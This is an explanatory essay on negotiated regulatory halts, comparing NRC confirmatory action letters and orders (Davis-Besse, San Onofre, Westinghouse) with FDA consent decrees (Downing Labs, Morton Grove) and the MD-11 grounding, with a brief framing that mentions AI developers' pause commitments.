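# Negotiated halts: confirmatory action letters, consent decrees, voluntary groundings and AI pause commitments

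## What a negotiated halt is

In November 2025, a McDonnell Douglas MD-11 cargo plane belonging to UPS lost its left engine during takeoff and crashed in Louisville, Kentucky. Three days later, UPS and FedEx announced that they were grounding their MD-11s on the manufacturer's recommendation. The next day, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered all MD-11s to stay on the ground until they had been inspected and any problems corrected (Golden and Schreiner, 2025, *FAA grounds all MD-11 cargo planes following deadly crash at UPS hub*).

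There was a halt on both days. A halt is a stop to an activity or product that is already under way or about to begin, and it lasts until the firm meets a stated condition or someone decides to resume. Closing a plant for good is therefore not a halt. Saturday's was an ordered halt, which an authority imposes without the firm's consent. Friday's was a negotiated halt, meaning that the firms had accepted the terms, whether or not anyone could legally enforce them. "Negotiated" fits the airlines' decision only loosely, since they said they were following the manufacturer's advice, but the term has to be broad enough to cover every firm that stops because it has said it will. The FAA also had a backstop power, the legal power to order the halt if the firms did not agree to it.

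Agreed halts take several forms in the United States: a reactor operator promises its regulator not to restart, a drug maker signs a court decree, or an airline parks its fleet. The same terms can describe an AI developer's pause commitment, which is a stated promise to stop or delay the training, internal use or release of a model. People often claim that most halts are agreed and that agreement is faster than an order. Testing either claim requires first deciding what counts as agreed, which is harder than it looks.

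### Three regulators and their powers

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear plants and materials, can suspend or revoke a licence or order the holder to stop an activity. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees food, drugs, medical devices and tobacco, can detain some products on its own authority but has to ask a federal court for an injunction against a firm. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation, can ground an entire aircraft type until operators have inspected and repaired their aircraft.

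The NRC's power is the most fully documented. Under its Enforcement Policy of August 2025, the NRC may demand immediate action, up to a shutdown, if a breach of its rules leaves the public without adequate protection, or if the breach stems from such a large failure of the licensee's controls that the NRC doubts the licensee can keep the plant safe (NRC, 2025). An order can take effect before any hearing if the NRC finds that public health, safety or security requires it, or if the violation was wilful. Otherwise the licensee gets the chance of a hearing first. Even without a violation, the NRC can demand measures beyond the existing regulations when new information reveals a hazard that nobody foresaw.

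The FDA's position is weaker. A reactor operator that refuses to agree to a halt may find an order already in force, but when a drug maker refuses, FDA staff have to build a case for the Department of Justice to take to court. The FDA's *Regulatory Procedures Manual* describes three kinds of court order. A temporary restraining order controls an emergency for ten days and can be extended for ten more, and a judge may consider the request without the defendant present. A preliminary injunction requires a full hearing, unless the firm consents, and can last until the case ends. A permanent injunction lasts until a court dissolves it. A firm that refuses to consent to a permanent injunction gets a trial, at which the government must prove every element of its case by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not).

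The backstop can be a power that belongs to a different government from the agency asking for the halt. When FDA staff plan to seize goods and fear that a dealer will ship them first, they find out whether the dealer will hold the goods voluntarily. If not, they can ask state officials for an embargo. A dealer who agrees to hold the goods has entered a negotiated halt on a very small scale.

### Five questions to ask of any halt

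Halts differ in more ways than the label on the document suggests. Five questions bring out most of the differences:

1. **Who decided to stop?** The firm may have acted alone, on a supplier's advice, at a regulator's request or under an order.
2. **What exactly stops?** A halt may cover every flight by one type of aircraft, or one production line, or a single step such as restarting a reactor while maintenance on it continues.
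3. **Who checks?** Sometimes the firm is the only party in a position to know whether the activity has really stopped.
4. **Who decides on the restart?** This includes the restart condition: what the firm must show, and to whom, before it may resume.
5. **What follows a breach?** The answer may be embarrassment, a letter, a fine or a finding of contempt, which is a court's finding that a party disobeyed its order and can bring fines or imprisonment.

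The answers can change while the halt looks the same from outside. The MD-11s were grounded on both the Friday and the Saturday, but by the Saturday the two airlines could no longer reverse their own decisions.

### A scale of legal force

The instruments can be ranked by how strongly the law backs them. The weakest is the unilateral announcement, in which a firm states publicly that it will stop. The announcement alone gives a regulator nothing to enforce, though the firm may be sincere and customers, insurers or employees may hold it to its word. The voluntary grounding of an airline's fleet is one example. An AI developer's published promise to pause is another, if no authority has recorded it and no contract or court order backs it.

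The next form is the recorded commitment. The standard American example is the confirmatory action letter (CAL), in which the NRC writes down what a licensee has agreed to do about a safety problem. The letter adds a good deal to a bare announcement, since there is now a text, a date and a government agency that expects the licensee to perform, but it does not add legal force. The NRC's *Proposed Enforcement Policy Revisions*, a staff paper on amending the Enforcement Policy, states that a CAL, unlike a confirmatory order, is not enforceable.

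That contrast follows from the NRC's definitions. The 2025 policy defined a violation as a failure to comply with a requirement, and a requirement as something legally binding, such as a statute, a regulation, a licence condition or an order. A promise recorded in a CAL is not a requirement, so a licensee that breaks it has not committed a violation by that fact alone. The NRC's corresponding response is a notice of deviation, in which it asks the licensee to explain in writing what it has done or will do to correct the problem, and by when. The NRC's Enforcement Manual (2024) likewise grouped CALs with "additional enforcement-related tools", in a different chapter from orders.

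The next stronger instrument is the confirmatory order. The licensee and the NRC again agree on the terms first, but the NRC then issues them as an order, so a breach is a violation and can bring a civil penalty. Many of these orders come out of mediation. According to NRC staff, the parties normally turn a mediated settlement into a confirmatory order, and in mediation the agency seeks broader corrective action than ordinary enforcement would produce, such as changes at every plant a company runs instead of only the one at fault. In return, the agency may reduce or drop a penalty. Agreed terms can therefore be more demanding than imposed ones.

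A consent decree is a court order whose terms the government and the defendant have agreed on. In FDA cases it is usually a permanent injunction, and a firm that disobeys it risks civil or criminal contempt. A unilateral order, which an authority or a court imposes without the firm's agreement, ranks above it on the scale.

The steps in this ranking are very uneven. Nearly all of the difference in legal force is between a commitment that an agency has only recorded and one that it has turned into an order. Breaching a confirmatory order is a violation, as is breaching an order that the NRC imposes against the licensee's wishes. Similarly, according to the FDA manual, a judge may enter a permanent injunction after a hearing or as the result of a negotiated settlement, and it binds the firm equally in either case. The unilateral order differs in that an authority can use it against a firm that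 would never have signed.

The definition of a CAL has been changing, which matters for counting halts. In August 2025, NRC policy still described the letter as confirming a voluntary agreement to remove "significant concerns" about health and safety, safeguards or the environment. The NRC staff had noticed that this set a stricter test for the unenforceable letter than for the enforceable order, whose definition mentions no level of concern. They proposed "specific concerns" instead, because the agency already used CALs to record the commitments in licensees' performance improvement plans. Nobody would think most of those commitments necessary to remove a significant safety concern.

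Safford, the Commission's secretary, recorded in *Staff Requirements* (2025) that the commissioners had approved the staff's revisions, subject to edits. The NRC (2026) announced in the Federal Register that the revised policy took effect on 27 February 2026, and the NRC's *Enforcement Manual Change Notice* (2026) confirms that the changes included the definition of a CAL. If the staff's account of how the agency uses these letters is right, many CALs halt nothing, so counting CALs would overstate the number of negotiated halts, possibly by a lot.

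### Consent and legal force are separate properties

People often use "voluntary" to mean two things: that a firm agreed to something, and that it remains free to change its mind. A confirmatory action letter is voluntary in both senses, at least as far as the letter itself goes. A consent decree is voluntary only in the first sense, because the firm could have refused to sign and gone to trial, but changing its mind has no legal effect once the judge has entered the decree. A firm may or may not have consented to a halt, and the law may or may not be able to compel it, and all four combinations occur.

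| | The firm accepted the terms | The firm did not accept the terms |
|---|---|---|
| **Breach of the instrument is itself a breach of law** | Confirmatory order; consent decree | Unilateral agency order; injunction after a contested trial |
| **Breach of the instrument is not itself a breach of law** | Unilateral announcement; confirmatory action letter | A recommendation or request that the firm has not taken up |

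Many halts begin in the bottom right-hand cell. Golden and Schreiner quoted Boeing, which had merged with McDonnell Douglas, as saying it had recommended that the three operators of the MD-11 freighter suspend flights. Such a recommendation does not halt flights until an operator accepts it.

The table also takes no account of the powers behind each instrument. The NRC stated that it expects licensees to keep the commitments in a CAL and will consider issuing orders, as needed, to make sure that they do. The CAL itself is unenforceable, but the agency can follow it with an order that is enforceable. An identical letter from a body with no power to issue orders would sit in the same cell of the table but would be worth much less. This backstop power therefore needs recording separately from both consent and legal force, and it is the first thing to check when comparing a CAL with a promise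 made outside any licensing system.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a reactor is already down for refuelling when its owner promises the NRC not to restart it until engineers have resolved some problem. The promise fits the definition of a halt even though nothing stops that day, because the restart is the activity about to begin. But the halt has no effect until the day the reactor would otherwise have gone back into service. If the owner had planned a 30-day outage and the reactor returns after 90, the promise accounts for at most 60 of those days. Crediting the agreement with shutting the reactor down would overstate its effect, and measuring the time from the discovery of the problem to a shutdown that was coming anyway would overstate how fast agreement works.

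There are good reasons to count a halt as negotiated even when the firm agrees only an hour before an order would issue, though the coming order may well be what moved it. Outsiders can rarely establish what a firm expected. The airlines that parked their MD-11s cited the manufacturer's advice, and the public statements do not show whether they also saw the FAA's order coming. Excluding agreement under pressure would also leave very few CALs to study, since the NRC's power to issue orders lies behind every one. The distinction can matter legally as well, because if the NRC accepts a letter in place of the order it was about to sign, there is no order for the firm to violate. The classification does not show how many firms would have stopped without the threat of an order, so a high share of agreed halts is weak evidence of goodwill.

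In the last case, an authority first orders a firm to stop, and the firm then negotiates its return. Suppose a judge grants the FDA a temporary restraining order against a drug maker, and before the order expires in ten or twenty days, the company consents to a permanent decree that sets the terms for resuming production. The company has then agreed to continue a halt that it did not agree to start. A researcher who went by the final document would classify this as an agreed halt, while one who went by the first day would classify it as ordered, so they could report quite different totals from the same set of cases. It is more useful to classify a halt by how it began and to note separately who settled the restart condition, which makes this an ordered halt with a negotiated restart. By the same rule, the MD-11 grounding counts as negotiated for UPS and FedEx, even though after one day they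 could no longer end it on their own.

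## Confirmatory action letters at nuclear plants

Before sending a confirmatory action letter, NRC staff usually raise a safety problem with the licensee by telephone or at a meeting, and the licensee explains what it will do. A senior NRC official then writes to the licensee setting out what it has promised. The licensee does not countersign the letter. Taylor (1992), then head of the NRC's staff, sent the commissioners a standard form for these letters in *Staff Guidance on the Use of Confirmatory Action Letters*. The form introduced the list of promises with the words "it is our understanding that". A licensee that thought the NRC had misunderstood had to report the difference immediately.

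### Writing and closing a letter

The NRC's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Enforcement Manual* (2024) gives the detailed procedure. The NRC has since revised the manual, but the only change to CALs listed in the July 2026 revision was the new definition. The manual is for internal use, and according to the NRC's *Enforcement Guidance*, failure to follow it does not invalidate an enforcement action.

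For a nuclear plant, one of the NRC's regional offices normally prepares the letter and the regional administrator signs it. The director of the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation at headquarters, or someone acting for the director, must concur before it goes out. The region must also consult the Office of Enforcement, which tracks these letters across the agency but cannot veto them. In 1992, a region had to coordinate with headquarters by telephone but did not normally need its concurrence.

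NRC staff have to describe the problem in the letter, including how and when it came to light. They also describe the discussion that led to the agreement, including the names and positions of the main participants and whether they met or spoke by phone. They list the agreed actions, with completion dates where appropriate, and the reports that the licensee must send. They also warn the licensee that the NRC may still issue an order or punish any violation that led to the letter. The NRC makes the letter public where it can, but does not routinely issue a press release.

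Staff can use a CAL to record almost any kind of promise. The manual gives nine examples, which are not exhaustive, and only two are halts: a temporary suspension of licensed activities, and an agreement to wait for NRC approval before resuming them. The others are measures such as audits, better training and equipment maintenance. A CAL can also help avoid a halt. If a company that handles radioactive materials breaches a licence condition that does not say how to correct the breach, staff can use a CAL to record temporary precautions that make an immediate suspension unnecessary. Staff can also send a brief CAL accepting commitments that a licensee has volunteered in its own letter, although the NRC discourages doing this routinely.

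Under NRC guidance, a CAL takes the place of an order that staff are more or less ready to issue. The problem must meet the threshold in the Enforcement Policy. In 2024 the NRC also told staff to use a CAL only for issues on which they would be likely to issue an order if the licensee refused. Taylor had set a firmer test, that staff "would not hesitate" to issue an order.

The staff should use an order instead of a CAL when the licensee will not agree to measures they believe necessary, when they doubt its integrity, when there is some likelihood that it will not comply, or when they have concluded that a letter will not achieve the result they want. They should also consider an order whenever they need a legally binding requirement. They may not use a CAL to remove a person from licensed work, because removal affects the person's rights and an order, unlike a letter, brings an opportunity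 for a hearing.

These tests make the record of CALs hard to interpret. If staff follow the manual, they send letters to the licensees they trust and orders to the rest. A high rate of kept promises might therefore show only that staff chose well, and would be poor evidence that an unenforceable promise restrains a firm nobody has screened.

Before a CAL can be closed, every office that helped develop it must review the licensee's submissions and agree to the closure. Staff decide case by case whether they need an inspection to confirm the work. For a complex technical problem, they may write up their review as a separate evaluation. The office that issued the CAL then closes it by writing to the licensee, but the NRC accepts that telling the licensee orally beforehand may be enough to let a plant restart.

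### What the licensee must do, and what it has only promised

A CAL does not oblige the licensee to keep its commitments, but the licensee does have a legal duty to report on them under Section 182 of the Atomic Energy Act, which staff invoke in every CAL. The licensee must tell the NRC in writing if it understands the commitments differently, if it cannot meet the schedule, and when it has finished. It must also give notice before changing or abandoning any commitment. Failing to send a required report is a violation.

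A licensee that restarted a plant contrary to its CAL without telling the NRC would therefore probably commit a violation. The licence and the regulations still apply while a CAL is in place, and some CALs merely confirm that the licensee will obey them. If the licensee complies with the reporting duty, the NRC learns of a planned breach in time to issue an order that takes effect at once.

The NRC has three responses to a missed commitment. The mildest is a notice of deviation, which staff normally attach to an inspection report. A demand for information is more serious, and staff use it when the failure makes them doubt they can rely on the licensee to meet NRC requirements and protect the public. The licensee must answer in writing under oath, within 20 days or another period the NRC sets. The NRC tells staff to send a demand only if an inadequate answer would probably lead to an order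 or other enforcement. The third response is an order that turns the commitments in the letter into requirements.

In 1992, a case involving Wrangler Laboratories had led the commissioners to ask whether the NRC could revoke a licence because its holder had broken a confirmatory action letter (CAL). Under Taylor's guidance, a breach was evidence of whether the licensee would meet the NRC's requirements. If the breach made the staff lose confidence that it would, they could issue an order or a demand for information.

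A confirmatory order binds the licensee to carry out its terms and lets people whom it adversely affects request a hearing. Courts have let the NRC limit these hearings to whether the order should stand, which leaves a plant's neighbours little room to argue for a stricter one. The licensee's consent makes an order easier to issue within the agency. According to the NRC, the director of the Office of Enforcement may delegate the signing of an immediately effective order only if it is a confirmatory order.

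The difference between a confirmatory action letter (CAL) and an order matters most for restarts. Taylor warned staff that a CAL could not legally require a licensee to get NRC approval before resuming work, but he allowed them to use one to record the licensee's agreement to wait for written approval.

Before 1992, NRC staff were supposed to consider an order if the corrective work was likely to take more than 30 days. Taylor dropped that limit and told staff to consider an order whenever performance problems led to a long shutdown and the NRC wanted a part in the restart decision. If speed mattered, staff could issue a CAL first and consider an order later, usually a confirmatory order.

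### Westinghouse's Columbia fuel plant

Westinghouse makes nuclear fuel at a plant in Columbia, South Carolina. In May 2016, during an annual maintenance shutdown, employees found that uranium-bearing material had accumulated in a scrubber, a system that removes unwanted material from several of the plant's processes. Analysis showed much more uranium than anyone had anticipated, and the NRC began an inspection. Enough enriched uranium in one place can start a nuclear chain reaction, and fuel plants guard against this partly by limiting how much can collect in any one vessel.

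The NRC sent Westinghouse a confirmatory action letter recording the corrective actions the company would complete before restarting some of its uranium processing. *NRC Sends Confirmatory Action Letter to Westinghouse Nuclear Fuel Facility*, the agency's announcement, which the Pennsylvania citizens' group Three Mile Island Alert reposted, reported no actual harm but acknowledged that there might have been a potential for it.

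The halt covered only some of the plant's operations, and the promise concerned their restart, so the NRC did not have to make Westinghouse shut anything down. Under the 2024 manual, a regional office could issue such a letter to a fuel plant without the concurrence of the headquarters office responsible for nuclear materials, unless that office asked to be involved. If Westinghouse had decided to restart early, it would have had to notify the NRC, which would then have had to decide quickly whether to issue an order. The CAL also left the NRC free to pursue any violations that had allowed the uranium to build up.

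### Davis-Besse and the move from letter to order

The Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio was down for much longer. Its owner, FirstEnergy, had shut it for refuelling in February 2002, on a date it had negotiated with the NRC. In early March, workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten a cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold back the coolant. That month the NRC issued a CAL in which FirstEnergy agreed to get the NRC's approval before restarting. The letter governed the shutdown for the next two years.

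The NRC allowed the restart on 8 March 2004 and issued a confirmatory order the same day. The order required FirstEnergy to bring in independent assessors every year for five years to examine how it ran the plant, including its engineering and safety culture.

The NRC was satisfied that the plant could run, but it most likely wanted an order at that point because its leverage was about to disappear. A reactor earns nothing while it is shut down, so FirstEnergy had a strong commercial reason to do whatever it had promised to do before Davis-Besse restarted. That reason was gone once the plant was selling electricity again, but the NRC still wanted five years of outside scrutiny. If an authority can really prevent a restart, a firm's promises about what it will do before restarting largely enforce themselves, unlike its promises about what it will do afterwards.

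On this account, the NRC's long reliance on the letter needs explaining, because Davis-Besse closely matched the case Taylor had described, a long shutdown over performance with the NRC closely involved in the restart decision. His guidance suggested considering an order well before the second year. But he left the choice to the staff's judgement, and they may have seen little to gain from legal force while they could still withhold their approval of the restart. The case provides less evidence than it might about the strength of letters, because although FirstEnergy kept waiting for an approval that the letter did not legally require, it knew that the NRC could order it to wait.

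### San Onofre and the public's right to a hearing

The agreements at Columbia and Davis-Besse were between the NRC and each plant's licensee. At San Onofre, a two-reactor plant on the coast of southern California, an environmental group argued that the public had a right to take part.

The plant's owner, Southern California Edison, had replaced the steam generators in Units 2 and 3. These are large heat exchangers in which hot, radioactive water from the reactor runs through thousands of thin metal tubes. In January 2012 a tube in Unit 3 leaked and Edison shut the reactor down. Unit 2 was already out of service for refuelling. On 27 March the head of the NRC's regional office sent Edison a CAL about the degraded tubes. According to the NRC's *The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's Decision* (2013), the agency confirmed its understanding of several actions that Edison would take on the steam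 generators before restarting either unit. Edison eventually proposed running Unit 2 at 70 per cent power.

On 18 June 2012, Friends of the Earth asked for a hearing under Section 189a of the Atomic Energy Act, which gives people whose interests are at stake an opportunity for a hearing when the NRC amends a licence. The group argued that the CAL, together with the process for resolving the issues the letter raised, was a "de facto" licence amendment.

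The five commissioners who head the NRC divided the request in November. They sent a complaint about the steam generators to the agency's senior staff official, under a procedure that lets anyone request enforcement action (NRC, 2013). They referred the argument about a hidden amendment to the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board Panel, which supplies the administrative judges who hear licensing disputes.

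#### The case for a hearing and the NRC staff's reply

The case for a hearing depends on the effect of the NRC's approval, whatever the approval is called. If it lets a licensee operate in a way its existing licence does not allow, it has changed the licence, and the public should have the same rights as if the licensee had applied for an amendment. At San Onofre, Edison proposed to run a reactor at reduced power because its steam generators were worn, and it submitted its technical justification in response to the CAL. In its *Amicus Response in Support of Friends of the Earth*, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) argued that San Onofre could not legally resume operation unless Edison applied for an amendment and received it through a public proceeding before judges.

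Under the process that Edison and the NRC staff were following, outsiders could read the letter and Edison's replies, but they had no right to put their own experts before a judge or to make Edison's experts answer questions under oath. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reported that when Edison asked in April 2013 to restart one reactor by the summer, the NRC had indicated that it would decide the request without first holding a public hearing.

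The NRC's manual still gives the staff's general answer, which is that neither a CAL nor the actions needed to close one are licence amendments. If something does require an amendment, the licensee must apply for it separately, and the public then gets whatever hearing rights go with that application. The staff's position makes some sense, because a letter that creates no binding duty except to report is an odd way to enlarge what a licence permits. It also helps preserve the flexibility Taylor valued in CALs, much of which would be lost if every important restart letter led to litigation.

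Both sides accepted that Edison needed a licence amendment only if its plan went beyond the existing licence. They disagreed about who should decide whether it did. In a CAL process, the licensee and the staff settle that question between them, and anyone who thinks they got it wrong cannot take the matter to a judge. The staff assumed in their reply that they would recognise when a plan needed an amendment, which Friends of the Earth disputed.

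#### The ruling and the closure

The board's three judges, who are independent of the NRC staff, heard argument in March 2013 and ruled partly in favour of Friends of the Earth on 13 May. According to the NRC's *ASLB* (2013), they concluded that "this particular" CAL process, in which Edison was seeking to restart Unit 2, was effectively a licence amendment proceeding.

The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Memorandum and Order* (2013) quotes the commissioners as asking whether the letter issued to Edison was a de facto amendment, but the judges ruled on the whole process. The broader ruling helped Friends of the Earth, because a letter of March 2012 could hardly have authorised a restart plan that did not yet exist. If there was an amendment, it lay in the staff's later review and approval of Edison's plan. The ruling therefore threatened only CALs that lead to a contested restart decision,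 not ordinary letters about training or maintenance.

The ruling also did not guarantee a hearing before the restart. The NRC may put a licence amendment into effect before holding a hearing if it finds that the change involves no significant hazards. The agency had proposed such a finding for an amendment Edison had requested, and Friends of the Earth and NRDC cited the board's ruling in their comments on the proposal. If the plant had stayed open, the next dispute might well have been about when to hold the hearing.

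Macfarlane (2013) had announced in *Statement of NRC Chairman Allison M. Macfarlane* that the parties had until 7 June to appeal to the commissioners. On the day of the deadline, Edison announced that it would close both units permanently. It cited uncertainty over whether and when Unit 2 could return to service, which the board's ruling had increased.

A week later, the NRC staff asked the commissioners to vacate the ruling, which would cancel its legal effect. The staff argued that the ruling was moot because Edison no longer wanted to restart either unit under the CAL process. Friends of the Earth and NRDC opposed the motion and pointed out that the judges had been unanimous. The commissioners agreed that the ruling was moot and vacated it.

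The ruling therefore binds nobody today. A group that objected to another restart could still use the judges' reasoning, since the hearing right in Section 189a does not depend on the San Onofre case, but it would have to win the argument anew. The NRC's manual also supports the staff's position. The agency added guidance on processing CALs in December 2012, six weeks after the commissioners referred the San Onofre question to the board, though the timing alone does not prove a connection.

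The criticism still applies after the ruling. A member of the public can ask the NRC to take enforcement action against a plant, but the request goes to the agency's staff, who may be the people negotiating the restart. Friends of the Earth had the stronger argument on this point. A CAL works well as a quick record of what a licensee will do while it is shut down because the process is informal. But when the NRC uses the same process to approve a new way of running a damaged reactor, that informality removes the only independent check on whether the licence allows the change.

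### CALs under Executive Order 14300

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which requires the NRC to review its regulations and guidance and revise them wholesale. There is little sign so far that the order has changed how the agency uses CALs.

Work on the new definition of a CAL began long before the president signed the order, although the definition took effect nine months after the signing. The NRC described the revised Enforcement Policy as a staff initiative to incorporate lessons learned, and had invited public comment on the revisions in December 2020. Dorman (2024), in *Proposed Revisions to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Enforcement Policy*, sent the revisions to the commissioners for approval sixteen months before the order.

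The policy may change again. When the commissioners approved the revisions in November 2025, they instructed staff to seek approval for any further changes arising from the order, according to Safford's record.

The reforms have already changed the NRC's hearing rules, which bear more directly on the San Onofre question. In a rule that took effect on 15 May, the NRC (2026) gave itself more flexibility in how it conducts mandatory hearings, which it must hold in certain licensing cases even if nobody objects. Friends of the Earth was claiming a hearing on request, so the rule does not answer its argument. But Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) also lists the streamlining of the NRC's rules of practice and procedure. Such changes could make a hearing harder or easier to obtain at the next disputed restart, even if the guidance on CALs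 stays the same.

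## FDA consent decrees

Unlike the NRC, the FDA needs a judge to stop a firm. Government lawyers negotiate an injunction with the firm before suing, then file the lawsuit and the settlement together. Once the judge signs the settlement, the firm's promises become a court order.

Firms may have little room to negotiate a consent decree. *Deconstructing the Consent Decree*, by Weinman, Oyster and Band, describes a draft with many terms that the FDA will not discuss. It cites an FDA lawyer who said in 1978 that the agency filed only cases it expected to win in full, so a firm that wanted to settle essentially had to accept the agency's terms.

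### From inspection to signature

At the end of an inspection, the FDA investigator gives the firm a list of the problems found, called a Form 483. If the firm does not correct them, the FDA can send a warning letter. The agency generally tries letters and recalls before it considers going to court, and this stage can last years. The government sued Morton Grove Pharmaceuticals, an Illinois maker of cough syrups and nasal sprays, more than ten years after the first of five inspections that found manufacturing problems, according to Citeline's *Wockhardt's Illinois Drug Firm Closed In FDA Settlement After GMP Problems Found*.

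FDA staff then decide whether to refer the case to the Department of Justice. Weinman and colleagues list the situations in which the FDA usually favours an injunction:

- A current health hazard, or gross deception of consumers, calls for immediate action.
- A firm owns a large amount of illegal product and has refused to recall it, or has recalled it so poorly that the public is still at risk.
- A firm has persisted in bad practices that have not yet caused harm, and other measures have failed to correct them.

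A record of earlier warnings helps in the first two situations, but the FDA does not require one, so it can skip the warning letter if a case is dangerous enough. Injunction cases are uncommon. There were ten to fifteen a year between 2013 and 2019.

Before suing, the government generally sends the firm a proposed decree. If the two sides agree, the Justice Department files the complaint and submits the decree to a judge for approval. If they don't agree, it usually files the complaint and asks the court for an injunction.

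A judge can sign a consent decree within days of the complaint. The Department of Justice sued Downing Labs, a Dallas drug compounder, on 4 January 2016, according to its *District Court Enters Permanent Injunction to Prevent Dallas Compounding Pharmacy and Three* (2016), and the judge signed the decree on 8 January. In the Morton Grove case, the government filed its complaint on 17 August 2022, as The Pharma Letter's *US Court orders Wockhardt unit to stop making adulterated drugs* (2022) reported, and the judge signed two days later. In both cases, the parties had finished negotiating before the lawsuit began.

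### What the government must be ready to prove

The legal basis for FDA consent decrees is 21 U.S.C. 332, which allows federal district courts to restrain violations of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. If talks fail and the firm insists on a trial, the government has to prove a violation.

In disputes over manufacturing quality, the violation is usually dealing in "adulterated" drugs, a term that is much broader in law than in everyday use. The complaint against Downing Labs alleged that the firm had prepared drugs in insanitary conditions that might have contaminated them, and that its methods and controls fell short of current good manufacturing practice, the federal standard for making drugs. To prove either allegation, the government would not have had to show that any particular vial was contaminated or that a patient had fallen ill. It would have had to show a link to interstate commerce,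 but for one of the charges it was enough that an ingredient had crossed a state line.

Most of the evidence is likely to come from the agency's own inspections. The FDA's manual has sections on giving a firm adequate notice, updating the evidence with a new inspection and preparing declarations for the court. It advises that an injunction is more likely to succeed against a firm that has promised corrections before and not made them. A broken promise to the FDA therefore helps the government's case even if the promise had no legal force. Taylor's guidance at the NRC treated a broken CAL in much the same way.

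### The Downing Labs decree, clause by clause

Downing Labs, formerly NuVision Pharmacy, mixed its own medicines, including injections. In April 2013 it recalled some of its injections after patients reported fever, flu-like symptoms and soreness. The FDA asked it to recall all its sterile products in July 2013 and again in September 2014, and it refused both times, according to Pharmacy Times' *Compounding Pharmacy Forced to Stop Production Due to Insanitary Conditions* (2016). Lachman Consultants' *FDA Takes Injunctive Action Against Pharmacy Compounding Outsourcing Facility* (2016) reports that in October 2015 the firm recalled every unexpired sterile lot and told the FDA it would temporarily suspend sterile production.

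The halt counts as negotiated because of how it began, about three months before the decree. The decree extended it to the firm's other drugs and took away the firm's freedom to end it.

#### What stops, and who has to obey

In the *Consent Decree of Permanent Injunction* (2016), Judge Sam Lindsay of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas barred the defendants from making, holding or distributing drugs at or from the Dallas facility "unless and until" they had met a list of conditions. Animal drugs were exempt. A separate ban on shipping adulterated drugs had no such end point and would have applied to the defendants at any new premises.

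The decree names the company and three people, Ashley Michelle Downing, Christopher Van Downing and Roger Mansfield. The FDA's *Federal judge enters consent decree against Downing Labs* identifies them as the two co-owners and the pharmacist in charge. The decree also binds employees, agents, successors and anyone else working with the defendants who has actual notice of it. To ensure they had notice, the company had seven days to post the decree on a staff notice board and send everyone a copy, and 30 days to give the FDA a sworn list of recipients.

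The FDA's policy is to name individuals as defendants. It wants to hold the people who can fix the problem responsible for fixing it, and to prevent them from escaping the injunction by setting up elsewhere. Weinman and colleagues found only one injunction case since 2013 in which the government sued a company without naming anyone who worked there.

Morton Grove's decree is a less obvious example of a halt because it probably stopped very little production. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Consent Decree of Permanent Injunction* (2022) records the company's statement that it had already decided, for commercial reasons, to stop making drugs by August 2022, close the business and sell the site. But before reopening the plant, the company or a successor would have to meet conditions much like Downing's. Buyers do take on such duties, as Xellia Pharmaceuticals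 did when it bought Ben Venue Laboratories' factories and became bound by a modified version of the decree Ben Venue had signed in 2013.

The decree gave Morton Grove 60 days to destroy its stock under FDA supervision, except for three drugs that the agency considered medically necessary: carbamazepine suspension for epilepsy, dexamethasone elixir and megestrol suspension. The company could keep making these drugs and selling them to customers who had received an FDA-approved notice of the inspection findings. The only individual defendant, company president Gopalakrishnan Venkatesan, had taken responsibility for manufacturing a month earlier. The decree bound him only as president, and if he left he would be responsible only for what he had done while he was there.

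#### The route back

To reopen as the kind of business it had been, Downing Labs had to go through these steps:

1. It hires an expert, at its own expense, who has no other personal or financial ties to the defendants.
2. The FDA approves the expert's work plan in writing before the expert starts inspecting.
3. The expert inspects the facility and reviews every observation on the FDA's lists of April 2013, July 2014 and October 2015. The inspection has to cover fifteen subjects, from staff clothing and batch testing to whether anyone can delete laboratory data.
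4. The expert certifies in writing that the firm has corrected every deviation and now complies with good manufacturing practice.
5. The firm sends the FDA its own account of the corrections and gives notice that it has met the conditions.
6. The FDA begins an unannounced inspection within 45 days of that notice.
7. The FDA tells the firm in writing that it appears to comply.

The firm may not treat silence from the FDA as permission. The 45 days limit only how long the agency can wait before starting its inspection. It must then report the results "on an expedited basis", but the decree sets no deadline for this, so a firm that is losing money every week cannot tell from the decree when it will reopen. Morton Grove's terms gave even less certainty because they left the timing of the inspection to the FDA.

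The expert's independence is also limited, because the firm chooses and pays the expert. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas allowed Downing to use a consultant that Downing had hired before the decree. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois was stricter and barred the Morton Grove defendants from using anyone they had previously employed. But the FDA does not have to accept the expert's conclusions, since it inspects the plant itself before it decides.

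Downing could also give up its registration as an outsourcing facility, the category of compounder that must follow good manufacturing practice, and reopen as an ordinary compounding pharmacy that prepares medicines for identified patients. It would still have needed an outside expert, an FDA inspection and written permission, but the expert would have certified only that it had dealt with the insanitary conditions. The firm could therefore restart on easier terms if it accepted a smaller business.

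In either case, the decree makes the written permission a legal requirement, which a CAL cannot do. The decree also covers the period after a restart, as the confirmatory order at Davis-Besse did. An outside auditor had to inspect Downing at least every four months for a year, then every six months for four more years. The auditor would send each report to the FDA and the firm at the same time, and the firm normally had 30 days to correct any problem. At Morton Grove, audits would have taken place every six months for at least five years. The company's contract with the auditor also had to let the auditor talk to the FDA without the company's presence, knowledge or approval.

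#### A new stop by letter

Paragraph 14 of the Downing decree shifts the most power to the FDA. The agency can order the firm in writing to stop all production immediately if it determines, from an inspection or any other information, that the firm has broken the decree or the law, or needs to do more to comply. Lawyers call this power a "letter shutdown". The FDA can also order a recall, which the firm must begin within 24 hours.

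Congress gave the FDA no general power to shut a drug factory by letter, but a firm that signs a consent decree gives the agency that power over its own factories. The FDA then has something close to the NRC's backstop power over that firm. It seems to use this power sparingly. Weinman and colleagues knew of fewer than ten publicised occasions in about two decades when the FDA had used a decree to order a shutdown, a recall or another corrective step.

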